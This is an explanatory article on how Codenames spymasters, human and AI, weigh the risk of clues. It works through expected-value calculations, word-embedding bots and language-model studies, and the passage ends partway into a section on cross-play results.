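# How well language models judge risk when giving clues in Codenames

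## Codenames and the spymaster's choice

Codenames is a party board game that Vlaada Chvátil designed and Czech Games Edition published in 2015. Two teams race to find their own words among 25 on the table. On each team, one player, the spymaster, knows which words belong to whom but may give only one word and one number per turn as a clue. The other players, the guessers, use that clue to pick words. One of the 25 words is an assassin, and a team that picks it loses immediately. Each turn, the spymaster therefore has to decide how many words to hint at and how close the clue can come in meaning to the dangerous ones.

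Since 2019 computer scientists have written programs that play both roles. The early ones relied on numerical measures of word similarity, and many of the later ones are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The rules

The players lay out 25 cards with a word on each. A key card, which only the two spymasters see, assigns nine of the words to the team that goes first and eight to the other team. Seven words are civilians, or bystanders, and belong to neither team. The remaining word is the assassin.

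A clue consists of a word and a number, such as "Star: 3", a sample clue on the publisher's Codenames website. The number normally tells the guesser how many words on the board the spymaster is hinting at, and those words are called the targets. The clue word may not be a word on the board or a form of one. The guesser picks words one at a time and learns after each pick whose word it was. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) states that the guesser must pick at least one word, may stop after any correct pick, and may go one pick beyond the clue number. A clue number of zero removes the upper limit, but this almost never comes up. The extra pick lets a team go back for a word it missed on an earlier turn. The guesser also makes part of the decision about risk, because a guesser who is unsure of the third word in a clue for three can stop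 after two correct picks.

The consequences of a wrong pick vary widely. A civilian ends the turn. An opponent's word ends the turn and leaves the opponents with one fewer word to find. The assassin ends the game. Archibald and Brosnahan (2024), in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, count 36 possible outcomes for a single turn, based on how many of its own words the team found and which kind of wrong word, if any, ended the turn. A guesser can pick the assassin through sensible reasoning. In an example from the University of Liverpool's *Codenames Guide NPDC21*, players thinking of Olympic sports might pick the assassin, ROW, because it suggests rowing.

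Research papers sometimes say "codemaster" for the spymaster and "operative" for the guesser.

### Two clues for one board

Suppose that a game is well under way, nine words remain, and it is the red team's turn.

| Owner | Words left on the board |
|---|---|
| Red | KNIGHT, BISHOP, CLOCK |
| Blue | RIVER, GLOVE, TRAIN |
| Civilians | LEMON, MAPLE |
| Assassin | CASTLE |

The red guesser sees the same nine words without the owners.

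One possible clue is "hour 1", for CLOCK. It will almost certainly work. A guesser might think of rush hour and pick TRAIN, which would give blue a word, but few people would because CLOCK is much closer. The drawback is that red still has two words to find, so blue gets another turn, and the obvious clue for KNIGHT and BISHOP still points to CASTLE.

The other possible clue is "chess 3". The spymaster means KNIGHT, BISHOP and CLOCK (tournament players use a chess clock), and red wins at once if the guesser finds all three. But many people call the rook a castle, so a guesser who has never seen a chess clock will reasonably pick KNIGHT, BISHOP and CASTLE, and red loses. The guesser might also pick CASTLE before KNIGHT or BISHOP.

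The chess clue is still risky with a lower number. With "chess 2", the guesser has three tempting words for two picks, and even with "chess 1" the guesser could pick CASTLE. Much of the risk comes from the clue word. Stephenson and colleagues use the average clue number to measure how much risk a spymaster takes, which is reasonable over a hundred games but can be misleading for a particular clue.

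When a clue is too close to the assassin, changing the clue word is often the better option. On the sample board in *Cooperation and Codenames* (Kim, Ruzmaykin and colleagues, 2019), "river" would suit AMAZON, but the assassin is STREAM. Kim and colleagues suggest "archer 3" instead. That clue covers more words (WAR, AMAZON and CENTAUR) and is less closely related to the assassin.

The risk of a clue also depends on which word the guesser is likely to pick if they miss a target. Koyyalagunta, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings*, show a board on which a program gave the clue "salmon" for FISH and BISON. Hardly anyone would connect salmon with BISON, but the only other words related to the clue, PIRATE and PORT, belonged to the same team, so a guesser who missed BISON would probably still pick one of their team's words. Another program's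 clue on that board, "animals", fitted its targets BISON and CAT much better but was the worse clue because it also fitted the opponents' CALF and MAMMOTH.

### When the danger is worth accepting

Whether red should prefer "hour 1" or "chess 3" depends largely on how many words blue has left. If blue has three left, red probably has time to collect its words with safer clues. But if blue has found GLOVE and TRAIN and needs only RIVER, it will very likely finish on its next turn, so red will probably still lose if it gives a safe clue for one word. "Chess 3" is as dangerous as before, but it is now red's best chance. Archibald and Brosnahan argue more generally that a spymaster should be more willing to try for all the remaining words when the opponents have one word left. Stephenson and colleagues add that a team well ahead can play safe.

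Risk calibration means choosing a clue word and number so that the expected gain is worth the danger in that position. Each added target brings an expected gain, which depends on how likely the guesser is to find the word and how much one more word helps in the race. It also brings an expected loss, which depends on how likely the wider clue is to lead the guesser to a wrong word and how much that word would hurt. A clue is overcautious if it leaves out a target whose expected gain exceeds its expected loss, and overreaching if it includes a target whose expected loss exceeds its expected gain. The danger that a given gain justifies can be calculated, and it changes with the score.

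Both terms describe the spymaster's decision, not how the turn came out. If the guesser happens to play tournament chess, "chess 3" succeeds, but it was still an overreaching clue if the spymaster had no good reason to expect success and red could have waited. A well-judged gamble will also sometimes hit the assassin, so one game is weak evidence of a spymaster's calibration.

A spymaster can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to misjudge what the guesser will pick. Every spymaster relies on some estimate of this, called a guesser model, even if it is unwritten. A spymaster who goes to chess tournaments may think CLOCK is an obvious pick and not notice that the guesser might pick CASTLE. The second mistake is to judge the guesser correctly but take too much or too little risk. A spymaster may know that half of all guessers would pick CASTLE and still give "chess 3" when blue is far behind,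 or know that the odds are decent and not give the clue when blue is about to win.

In both cases, the game record shows that the clue was "chess 3", the guesser picked CASTLE and red lost. But a better sense of how people associate words would help only the first spymaster. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to find out what the spymaster expected. In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) have the spymaster list its targets along with the clue, while the guesser receives only the clue. The list shows which words the spymaster was aiming at, but not how confident it was.

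Work on other games suggests that even this division may be too simple for language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines whether a model's poor moves on a simple grid come from false beliefs about its situation, wrong preferences, or a failure to act on the beliefs and preferences it has. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway. A language model playing spymaster could in principle do the same, by naming CASTLE as a danger in its reasoning and then giving the chess clue.

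### Programs as players

Codenames appeals to researchers partly because the spymaster has to inform one particular listener under a very tight limit, and every error has a visible consequence. Jaramillo, Charity and colleagues (2020) point out in *Word Autobots* that programs have done well in some supposedly cooperative games while largely ignoring their partners, but in Codenames the partner's behaviour is critical. Archibald and Brosnahan say that, in a certain sense, no clue word is inherently better than another for a given set of targets, because a clue's value depends on the spymaster and guesser connecting words in the same way. People do this well with a sibling or a friend because they can draw on shared experience, according to Axios' *Word games show AI's limitations*. Hakimov and colleagues also had a more practical reason for using the game. Researchers can generate new boards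 at will, which makes it less likely that the test is already in a language model's training data.

The first Codenames programs used word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that stands for a word. Software computes these lists from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Two common methods are word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, and GloVe, which works from counts of how often words occur near each other. Treating each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, Kim and colleagues measure how far apart two words are by the cosine distance:

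distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

A guesser can use such a measure simply by picking the board word nearest to the clue. Kim and colleagues' spymaster checks every combination of its team's remaining words for a clue that is nearer to all the words in the combination than to any wrong word. The farthest target must also be within a fixed distance of the clue, and raising that limit makes the program more aggressive. This basic rule ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. It treats the assassin and a civilian at the same distance alike, and it doesn't consider how many words the opponents still need. Jaramillo and colleagues partly addressed the difference in harm by giving civilians a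 penalty of 1, opposing words 2 and the assassin 3.

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word of a passage. Large ones can also follow written instructions, which is how they come to play board games. Stephenson and colleagues give the model the rules in ordinary prose. On each turn they list the remaining words, sorted by owner, and ask for one word and a number in a fixed format. A model playing the guesser sees the words unsorted, names the one it most associates with the clue, and after a correct pick answers yes or no to whether it wants to continue. None of this includes a threshold or a table of penalties. How much danger the model accepts depends on its training and on the wording of the prompt, and a researcher can learn it only by watching the model play. (Jaramillo and colleagues' program built on GPT-2, an early language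 model, does not play like this. It takes only the word embeddings from GPT-2's first layer and then measures distances.)

### Two versions of the game

Most published results come from one of two versions, and the difference matters a great deal for risk.

In the single-team version, which Kim and colleagues used for a programming competition, one spymaster and one guesser clear the board without opponents. Their score is the number of turns they took, so lower is better. If they pick the assassin or uncover all of the absent opponents' words, they score 25. A team that uses a separate clue for each of its nine words and makes no mistakes scores 9, so picking the assassin is 16 points worse than the slowest flawless game. Stephenson and colleagues note that this scoring encourages slow and cautious play. It also nearly erases the difference between a civilian and an opposing word, because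 no opponent benefits when the team uncovers one of the opposing words.

In the full, two-team version of the game, each team has a spymaster and a guesser, and the result is a win or a loss. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena in which language models play one another, uses this version. A clue that covers few words can let the other team get ahead, because they move next, and losing to the assassin is no worse than losing the race by one word. A spymaster whose habits suit the single-team version may well be too cautious in this one.

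In the single-team version, Kim and colleagues and Jaramillo and colleagues average the number of turns over won games only, so a reckless team can look fast while its losses affect only the win rate. Archibald and Brosnahan object that average turns and win rate often fail to rank two teams. If one team wins slightly less often but in fewer turns, we can't tell from these measures which team plays better.

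Some studies use other arrangements. Hakimov and colleagues set one team of language models against a programmed opponent that uncovers one of its own words each turn by default, and none or two in some experiments. The team still has to race, but against a predictable pace. Koyyalagunta and colleagues use a board with only two kinds of word, the team's and the opponents', and always ask for clues to two targets. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cuts the board to six words, three targets and three decoys. The guesser gains a point for each right pick and loses one for each wrong pick. That board has no assassin, so a careless clue cannot cause an immediate loss.

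## Calculating when a riskier clue pays

To compare two clues, a spymaster needs the chance of each way the turn could go and the value of the position it would leave. The value of clue word c with number n is

value(c, n) = Σ P(outcome | c, n) × V(outcome)

Σ sums over all possible outcomes of the turn. P is the chance of an outcome given the clue, and it depends on the guesser. V is the team's chance of winning after that outcome or, in the single-team version, the expected total number of turns in the game. A well-calibrated spymaster gives the clue with the best total. A spymaster that misjudges the guesser has the wrong P, and one that takes too much or too little risk has the wrong V.

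### Predicting the picks

The simplest way to estimate P is to assume that a guesser tends to pick words that are similar to the clue. Let sim(c, w) be the cosine similarity between clue c and board word w (1 minus the cosine distance). Then the chance that the guesser picks w next is

P(w | c) = exp(a × sim(c, w)) / Σ exp(a × sim(c, v))

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator runs over every word v still on the board. After a correct pick that word leaves the board and the remaining words share out its chance. White, Pandey and Pan (2024), in *Communicate to Play*, use this formula with a = 1 for simulated players of Codenames Duet, a cooperative version for two players.

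The parameter a controls how closely the guesser follows the similarities. At a = 0 the guesser ignores the clue and picks at random. As a grows, the nearest word takes almost all of the probability. Take the board from earlier, on which red needs KNIGHT, BISHOP and CLOCK and the assassin is CASTLE, and suppose that the similarities to "chess" are 0.60 for KNIGHT, 0.55 for BISHOP, 0.45 for CASTLE, 0.30 for CLOCK and 0.10 for each of the other five words. (These numbers are invented.)

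| a | First pick is CASTLE | Third pick is CASTLE, after KNIGHT and BISHOP | Third pick is CLOCK, after KNIGHT and BISHOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 13% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 12% | 73% | 16% |
| 30 | 1% | 99% | 1% |

So with a guesser who follows the similarities closely, "chess 1" is almost safe and "chess 3" is almost certain to fail. A guesser who follows them less closely is more likely to survive the third pick, but only because they might pick LEMON instead.

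As *a* grows without bound, the formula describes a guesser that always picks the words nearest to the clue. This guesser never makes a mistake if the spymaster uses the same word embedding and keeps every target closer to the clue than any wrong word, as Archibald and Brosnahan's basic program does. Even an assassin only slightly farther from the clue than the last target then poses no risk. With any other guesser, such a narrow margin is dangerous.

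The formula can also go wrong, whatever the value of a, because the similarities are poor. *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (Shen, Hofer and colleagues, 2018) tested several measures of association on 1,460 people in a simplified Codenames with two targets and a fixed list of adjectives as clues. In the first experiment, a measure based on how often two words occur side by side predicted the guessers' most common answer 42% of the time, compared with 25% for word2vec and 10% for chance. To link HEART and PHONE, side-by-side counts favoured "empty", which people also strongly preferred, while word2vec favoured "insane" and a database of common-sense relations favoured "rough".

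### Speakers who predict their listeners

Linguists and psychologists study this kind of choice with a general theory called rational speech acts. In this theory, a speaker chooses words by predicting what a listener would infer from them, and the listener interprets them by assuming the speaker chose them this way. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) put the idea into equations and tested it with sets of three objects.

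Suppose that the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue" or "circle". "Circle" is more informative because it fits one object and "blue" fits two, so in their model the speaker says "circle" two times out of three. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A listener who hears "blue" can use these probabilities to infer which object the speaker meant. If both blue objects were equally likely beforehand, the blue square now has a 60% chance, since a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

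Frank and Goodman asked one group of people to bet on which word a speaker would use and another to bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group bet on the object without knowing the word, which measured how much each object stood out on its own. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. The correlation was still 0.87 after they removed the trivial cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100.

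In the supplement to the paper, Frank and Goodman make the chance of choosing a word proportional to exp(α × U), where U is the word's usefulness to the speaker. α plays the same role for the speaker as a does for the guesser. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains that the speaker chooses at random among true descriptions when α = 0, and always chooses the most useful one as α approaches infinity. A spymaster with a very high α always gives the clue it rates highest, but how good that clue is depends on how accurately the spymaster models the guesser.

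The theory also explains why the word that fits the targets best isn't always the best clue. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) gives an example from a task based on another board game, Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, in which a player must describe a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a fixed menu. For a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" fits perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool. "About the size of a chicken egg" scores 0.58 but fits only 231 objects, so it leaves less room for confusion. The best-fitting description differed from the most discriminating one on 38% of the candidate boards Huynh generated about size, but on only 4% of those about whether the objects were man-made.

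Frank and Goodman's model scores a clue only by how well the listener will understand it, so every misunderstanding is equally bad. In Codenames, some misunderstandings are worse than others, so White and colleagues subtract a penalty from a clue's usefulness. The penalty is the chance of the most likely game-losing word plus a fixed fraction of the chance of the most likely neutral word. In their formula, a 10% chance of losing the game immediately lowers a clue's score about as much as a drop in the target's chance from 60% to 54%. That penalty might be far too low, or too high, depending on what the team stands to lose.

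### One guess in the single-team version

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has found two targets this turn, and the clue points to a third. The guesser has a 60% chance of picking the target, a 30% chance of picking a civilian and a 10% chance of picking the assassin.

In the single-team version, suppose that the team can expect to finish in 8 turns if the guesser stops now, and in 7 if the guesser finds the target. A civilian ends the turn, but stopping would have ended it too, so the expected score stays at 8. The assassin makes it 25. The expected score from guessing is therefore

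0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 25 = 9.1

That is more than a turn worse than stopping, so the third target wasn't worth the risk, even though the guess succeeds six times out of ten. A correct guess saves one turn, while hitting the assassin adds 17. If the chance of finding the target stays at 60%, the guess breaks even when the chance of the assassin is 0.6/17, or about 3.5%. Making the target more likely doesn't help much. With a 90% chance of the target and a 10% chance of the assassin, the expected score is 8.8, which is still 0.8 turns worse than stopping.

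The spymaster in effect makes this decision at the start of the turn, by saying "3" instead of "2" with the same clue word. The guesser may never reach the third pick, but that reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion, so the answer is the same. The program that researchers first used for this version also required exactly as many guesses as the clue number, according to Stephenson and colleagues, so a guesser who doubted the third word could not stop.

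### The same guess in a race

In the two-team version, V is the chance of winning. Suppose that the game is level, and that the team wins 50% of the time if the guesser stops and 60% if the guesser finds the target. Guessing gives

0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 51%

so the guess just pays. The table applies the same 60%, 30% and 10% to teams that are behind and ahead.

| Position | Win chance if the guesser stops | Win chance if the target is found | Win chance from guessing | Break-even chance of the assassin |
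|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 10% | 40% | 27% | None |
| Level | 50% | 60% | 51% | 12% |
| Ahead | 90% | 95% | 84% | 3.3% |

The assassin costs a team whatever chance of winning it had. For the team that is ahead this is 90 percentage points, and for the team that is behind it is only 10. In general the guess pays if

p × G > q × V

where p is the chance of the target, G is the rise in the win chance from finding it, q is the chance of the assassin and V is the win chance if the guesser stops. For the team that is behind, no assassin chance is high enough to make stopping better. Even if every wrong pick were the assassin, guessing would win 24% of the time.

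Even when a team is behind, a desperate clue is worth giving only if the words it could win would change the result, for instance because they are the last ones the team needs. If finding the target raised the win chance only from 10% to 11%, guessing would give 9.6%, so the team should stop.

The kind of wrong word also matters. In the level game, suppose the 30% is the chance of picking an opponent's word, and uncovering it lowers the win chance from 50% to 45%. Guessing then gives a 49.5% chance of winning, so it is no longer worth the risk.

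In these examples, the threshold in the single-team version (3.5%) is almost the same as for a team comfortably ahead in the full game (3.3%). A spymaster that has learned to minimise its single-team score would therefore play every position as if it were comfortably ahead. The 25-point penalty also affects the published average scores for language models.

### Fixed rules and moving thresholds

So no fixed clue number is well calibrated. A clue for three can be right on one turn and wrong on the next, with the same words and the same guesser, because the opponents have taken a turn in between. Yet many programs use a fixed rule. The spymaster in Spendlove and Ventura's *Competitive Language Games as Creative Tasks with Well-Defined Goals* aims at two to four words whenever more than one is left, as a compromise between reserved and aggressive play. On the board with KNIGHT, BISHOP and CLOCK,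 that program could not give "hour 1" however far ahead it was. It also puts the assassin, the opponents' words and the civilians into one set of words to avoid. It ranks clues by a similarity score, which has to be converted into a probability before it can be compared with a break-even chance.

*Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (Bills, Blaylock and Archibald, 2024) comes closer to the calculation above. Its spymaster simulates how possible guessers would respond to each clue and chooses the clue with the highest expected score. Guessing one of the team's own words earns 1 point, an opponent's word loses 1, and a civilian scores 0. The assassin loses as many points as the team had words at the start, and each turn loses 1. These values come from a solitaire version of the game in which the final score is the team's number of words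 minus the turns taken and the penalties. For a team that started with nine words, the third guess in the example is worth 0.6 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.3 points, so it isn't worth making, and the break-even chance of the assassin is 0.6/9, or 6.7%. This scoring is sensible for the solitaire game, but in a race it would be too cautious for a team that is about to lose, because the assassin penalty stays at nine points however close the opponents are to winning. Bills and colleagues note that another scoring function could easily replace theirs.

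With the one-point rewards and penalties in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, the same guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 points on average, and any guess with a better than even chance of being right has a positive expected score. A language model that plays boldly in that game may be taking exactly the right amount of risk for it, so its results don't show whether it would play more cautiously with an assassin on the board.

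The game Connections has the same feature. One player, the setter, knows a secret word, and the others give each other clues to words that begin with the same letters. A clue succeeds if another guesser understands it and the setter doesn't, so it should be neither too obvious nor too vague. *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (Parikh and Ghosal, 2026) calculates how clear a clue should be, assuming everyone is equally likely to understand it. With two guessers, one of whom gives the clue, the other should have a 50% chance of understanding it. With five guessers, the best chance for each listener is about 33%, because at least one of the four listeners will probably understand a vaguer clue.

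### When an error looks like a temperament

A spymaster that keeps hitting the assassin may be weighing the risk correctly but misjudging how likely the guesser is to pick that word. Suppose that in the single-team example the spymaster puts the chance of hitting the assassin at 2% when it is really 10%. By its own estimate, a third guess improves the expected score from 8 to 7.74, so it gives a clue for three. The true expected score is 9.1, which is worse than stopping at two. With the reverse mistake, believing 10% when the truth is 2%, it would give a clue for two and look timid.

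A wrong value of a can cause the same problem. A spymaster that assumes a = 30 will estimate a 1% chance that the guesser picks CASTLE after "chess 1". If the guesser's a is actually 10, the chance is 12%. Telling this spymaster to be more careful might reduce its losses, but it would also make it pass up good clues in positions where its estimates were right. Bills and colleagues suggest that a spymaster that allows for noise in the guesser's picks does better with unfamiliar partners because it hedges, so some apparent caution is reasonable with such partners.

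A program that calculates expected values can still miss a risk large enough to determine whether a clue is worth giving. Bills and colleagues' spymaster draws ten simulated responses to each clue from each of its guesser models. If the true chance of hitting the assassin is 6.7%, the break-even point under their scoring, the assassin appears in none of the ten draws about half the time. Once the spymaster is nearly certain which model fits its partner, its estimate of a clue's value depends almost entirely on that model's ten draws. Because it compares many clues and picks the one with the best result, it will tend to favour clues whose dangers happened not to show up in those draws.

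### What a test of calibration would have to record

Game records usually contain the clue, the picks and the result. To test calibration properly, a researcher would also need the spymaster's predictions, before each pick, of how likely the guesser is to choose each word on the board or to stop. The researcher would then give the same clue on the same board to many guessers and count their picks. If the predictions are good, words given a 5% chance will be picked about 5% of the time. This has to hold for assassins in particular, because a spymaster could be accurate on average but underrate the chance of the guesser picking the assassin, which matters most.

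Telling an overreach from a break-even clue takes a fairly large number of guessers. If each guesser has a 10% chance of picking the assassin, there is about a one in eight chance that none of 20 guessers will pick it. If each has a 3.5% chance, that happens about half the time, so 20 guessers can't reliably separate the overreach from the break-even clue. With 200 guessers, the expected number of assassin picks is 20 for the overreach and 7 for the break-even clue.

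Existing collections of human play supply parts of this. White and colleagues use a set of 794 games of Codenames Duet by 153 people, which records the clue-givers' intended targets. But each game shows how one guesser responded to a clue, and pick rates require many responses to the same clue on the same board. Shen and colleagues did collect repeated responses. They gave each person 20 prepared problems and, in most experiments, asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. However, their game had no assassin, and a confidence of 4 out of 5 doesn't translate into a pick rate. They also found little evidence that speakers or listeners reasoned about each other as rational speech acts predicts. A simple similarity model may therefore be good enough for a spymaster, although people with nothing to lose may not bother to think through their partner's reasoning.

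Pick rates would show only whether the spymaster had the right P. To judge the decision, the researcher also needs V, which they could perhaps estimate by playing the game out many times from each position that the turn could lead to. They need pick rates for the clues that the spymaster rejected too, because the results of a clue for two don't show what a clue for three would have done. Huynh points out that Codenames allows too many clue words for anyone to calculate the best clue exactly, which is why that study used a fixed menu. A practical test would have to compare the chosen clue with a list of plausible alternatives.

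Without such a standard, seeing a spymaster change its clues from board to board doesn't show that it is judging risk. Huynh tested seven language models under three scoring rules, and in all 21 combinations the models' choices depended reliably on the objects in question. Yet in eight of the 21, the models did no better or worse than random choice, within statistical error, on the measure the task was designed to test. A language model playing Codenames could likewise consistently give clues for one word on some boards and four on others, for reasons unrelated to where the assassin is.

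## Simulated games between word-embedding bots

Most of the early research on clue-giving had two programs play Codenames together, since they can play hundreds of games without human players. A game is called self-play if the spymaster and guesser are the same program, and cross-play if they are different programs. A spymaster's clues can look safe in self-play but risky in cross-play, even if they are no riskier by the spymaster's own measure.

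### The 2019 competition

Four researchers at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, organised the first Codenames AI Competition in 2019. In *The Codenames AI Competition*, Summerville, Kim and colleagues invited entrants to write a spymaster, a guesser or both in Python, using the organisers' software. Each bot had 30 seconds per turn. The organisers would pair every spymaster with every guesser and rank each bot by its average score over all its partners, which rewarded clues that unfamiliar guessers could follow. Kim and colleagues describe a separate track in which an entrant's spymaster played with the same entrant's guesser, so the spymaster had to be clear to only that partner.

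Kim and colleagues also ran a tournament between their own bots. They built spymasters from word2vec, GloVe and combinations of the two, which join a word's two lists of numbers end to end. Some guessers instead used WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". Every spymaster played every guesser on the same 30 boards in the single-team version, with eight words to find.

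The IEEE Conference on Games (CoG) revived the competition in 2025 for language models. IEEE CoG's *Codenames AI Competition* requires every entrant to submit both a spymaster and a guesser. IEEE CoG's *Competitions* lists the event again for 2026.

### How a bot chooses its clue

Kim and colleagues' spymasters all follow the same procedure and differ only in the embedding that supplies the distances. The candidate clues are the 10,000 most common English words, with forms such as "rubs" and "rubbing" folded into "rub". In outline, the program does the following for each candidate:

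1. Measure the distance from the candidate to every word left on the board.
2. Find the wrong word closest to the candidate, whether it is a civilian, an opponent's word or the assassin.
3. Keep the team's words that are closer than that wrong word and also within a distance threshold. These are the targets.

The program then gives the candidate with the most targets. If several tie, it gives the one whose farthest target is closest.

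Kim and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't quite do this. It starts with single targets and replaces its best clue only when it finds a clue whose farthest target is closer. The farthest of two targets can't be closer than the best single target, so the pseudocode as printed would always give clues for one word. But their bots cleared some boards of eight words in three turns, so the program they ran must have favoured larger sets.

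It is also slow, because it tries all 255 combinations of eight words for each candidate clue. This is unnecessary, since the best three targets for a clue are always the three closest words. *codenames.py*, a GloVe-based bot, therefore sorts the team's words by similarity to the clue. Friedman and Panigrahi (2021) developed an approximate search that also avoids searching the whole vocabulary.

To see the procedure at work, take the earlier board again, where red needs KNIGHT, BISHOP and CLOCK and the assassin is CASTLE. Suppose that the program has only four candidates, with these invented distances:

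| Clue | KNIGHT | BISHOP | CLOCK | CASTLE | Closest other wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| chess | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| pawn | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| tournament | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.7, "hour" has one target, "chess" and "pawn" have two each, and "tournament" has three. The program gives "tournament 3", although CASTLE is only 0.02 farther from "tournament" than CLOCK is.

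### Turning the risk up and down

Kim and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each produces a different clue on the example board. At 0.5, "tournament" keeps only KNIGHT, so the program chooses between "chess" and "pawn" and gives "chess 2" because 0.45 is less than 0.48. At 0.3, the only clue left is "hour 1".

The threshold controls risk only indirectly, because it limits how far a clue can be from its targets, not how close it can be to the assassin. A clue at a distance of 0.29 from its target and 0.30 from the assassin passes even the most cautious threshold, while a clue at 0.55 from both targets and more than 0.95 from every wrong word fails the middle one. Lowering the threshold makes play safer mainly because it leaves fewer targets per clue, and because words that are very close in one embedding are more likely to be close in another.

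A cap on the clue number is cruder. With a cap of two and a threshold of 0.7, the program would give "chess 2" on this board, which drops CLOCK from the clue but leaves CASTLE as the next closest word. Spendlove and Ventura's cap of four would have no effect here, because red has only three words left.

A designer could instead require an extra margin around the assassin. If CASTLE must be at least 0.05 farther from the clue than the farthest target, the program can't give "tournament 3". If the margin is 0.15, it can't give "chess 2" either, so it gives "pawn 2". Unlike the threshold and the cap, this setting can treat the assassin differently from a civilian.

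In *codenames.py* the margin and the number of targets trade off against each other. The program scores a clue for k words as

score = margin × (k^a − 0.99) / rarity

The margin is the similarity of the farthest target minus the similarity of the closest wrong word. The parameter a, which the code calls aggressiveness, is 0.6 by default, and rarity is a number that grows as the clue word gets less common. With the default, the bracket is 0.01 for one word, 0.53 for two and 0.94 for three, so a clue for three beats a clue for two if its margin is more than about 56% as wide. On the example board, leaving rarity aside, "pawn 2" easily beats "tournament 3", and a would have to be almost 6 for the bot to prefer the latter. But the bot will hardly ever give a clue for one word when it can find one for two, and a comment in the code confirms that this is deliberate. It would therefore avoid "hour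 1" even if red were far ahead and only needed to be safe.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't protect against the assassin. *Automatically finding Codenames clues with GloVe vectors* suggests adding up the clue's distances from all the bad words and subtracting its distances from the targets. On our board, a clue could then make up for being 0.30 closer to CASTLE by being 0.06 farther from each of the other five wrong words. This is a bad trade, because making LEMON even less likely doesn't help a guesser who wasn't going to pick it anyway.

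### A penalty for coming close

Kim and colleagues' rule is all or nothing. Once every target is closer than every wrong word, the size of the gap no longer matters, which is why the program preferred "chess" to "pawn". Koyyalagunta and colleagues replaced the rule with a score that falls gradually as a clue gets closer to a wrong word:

g(c, I) = λB × Σ s(c, b) − λR × max s(c, r)

Here c is the clue, I is the set of targets, and s is similarity, defined as 1 minus the distance. The sum is taken over the targets b, and the maximum is taken over the opponents' words r. After trying values on separate boards, Koyyalagunta and colleagues set λB to 1 and λR to 0.5.

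Their boards have no civilians or assassin, so suppose all six wrong words on our board belong to the opponents. For KNIGHT and BISHOP, "chess" scores 0.60 + 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.925, and "pawn" scores 0.57 + 0.52 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.94. The program now gives "pawn", which fits the targets slightly worse but is much farther from CASTLE. If the risk weight λR were below 0.4 instead of 0.5, the program would choose "chess" again.

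This score works for comparing clues with the same number of targets, which is how Koyyalagunta and colleagues used it in their tests, but it would be a bad way to choose the number. The penalty depends only on the clue word, so adding any target with positive similarity to the clue raises the score. "Chess 3" scores 1.225, more than "chess 2" and more than "tournament 3" at 1.10, even though CLOCK is farther from "chess" than CASTLE is. A spymaster that used g to set its clue number would set it too high on nearly every turn.

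Koyyalagunta and colleagues also found that embeddings often produce clues that are obscure or too general. One program linked EGYPT and KING with "djedkare", an Egyptian ruler from the 25th century BC. Another linked KEY and PIPE with "artifact", which also fits CROWN and RACKET, two of the opponents' words. Embeddings learned from context can also fail to capture the connection between a thing and its parts, such as a hand and a finger, because people don't necessarily write about them in the same contexts.

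To deal with these problems, Koyyalagunta and colleagues add a term called DETECT to a clue's score:

DETECT(c) = λF × FREQ(c) + λD × (Σ d(c, b) − max d(c, r))

FREQ is −1/n, where n is the number of documents that contain the clue word in a sample of 1,701 from Wikipedia. Rarer words therefore lose more, but if n is above 1,667, the word is too common to be useful and FREQ is −1. The other part of the formula repeats the comparison between targets and wrong words with a different similarity, d, which comes from Dict2Vec, an embedding trained on dictionary definitions. These definitions tend to mention what kind of thing a word refers to and what that thing is part of.

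λF and λD are both 2 for most embeddings. A clue word that occurs in only one document therefore loses 2 points, as much as two perfectly matching targets can add to g, while a word that occurs in 100 documents loses only 0.02. The weights also make the program more cautious, because DETECT counts similarity to a wrong word as much as similarity to a target, while g counts it half as much.

The DETECT term changed one word2vec bot's clue for PIANO and GLASS from "flameworking" to "harpsichord", but it also changed the clue for GERMANY and AFRICA from "europe" to "zimbabwe", which is little or no better. Koyyalagunta and colleagues tested DETECT on people rather than bots, and it helped with every embedding they tried.

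### The same bots with a different partner

Stephenson and colleagues rebuilt the competition software and had three of the original bots play 100 single-team games in every pairing. The bot called "Combined" joins the word2vec and GloVe lists.

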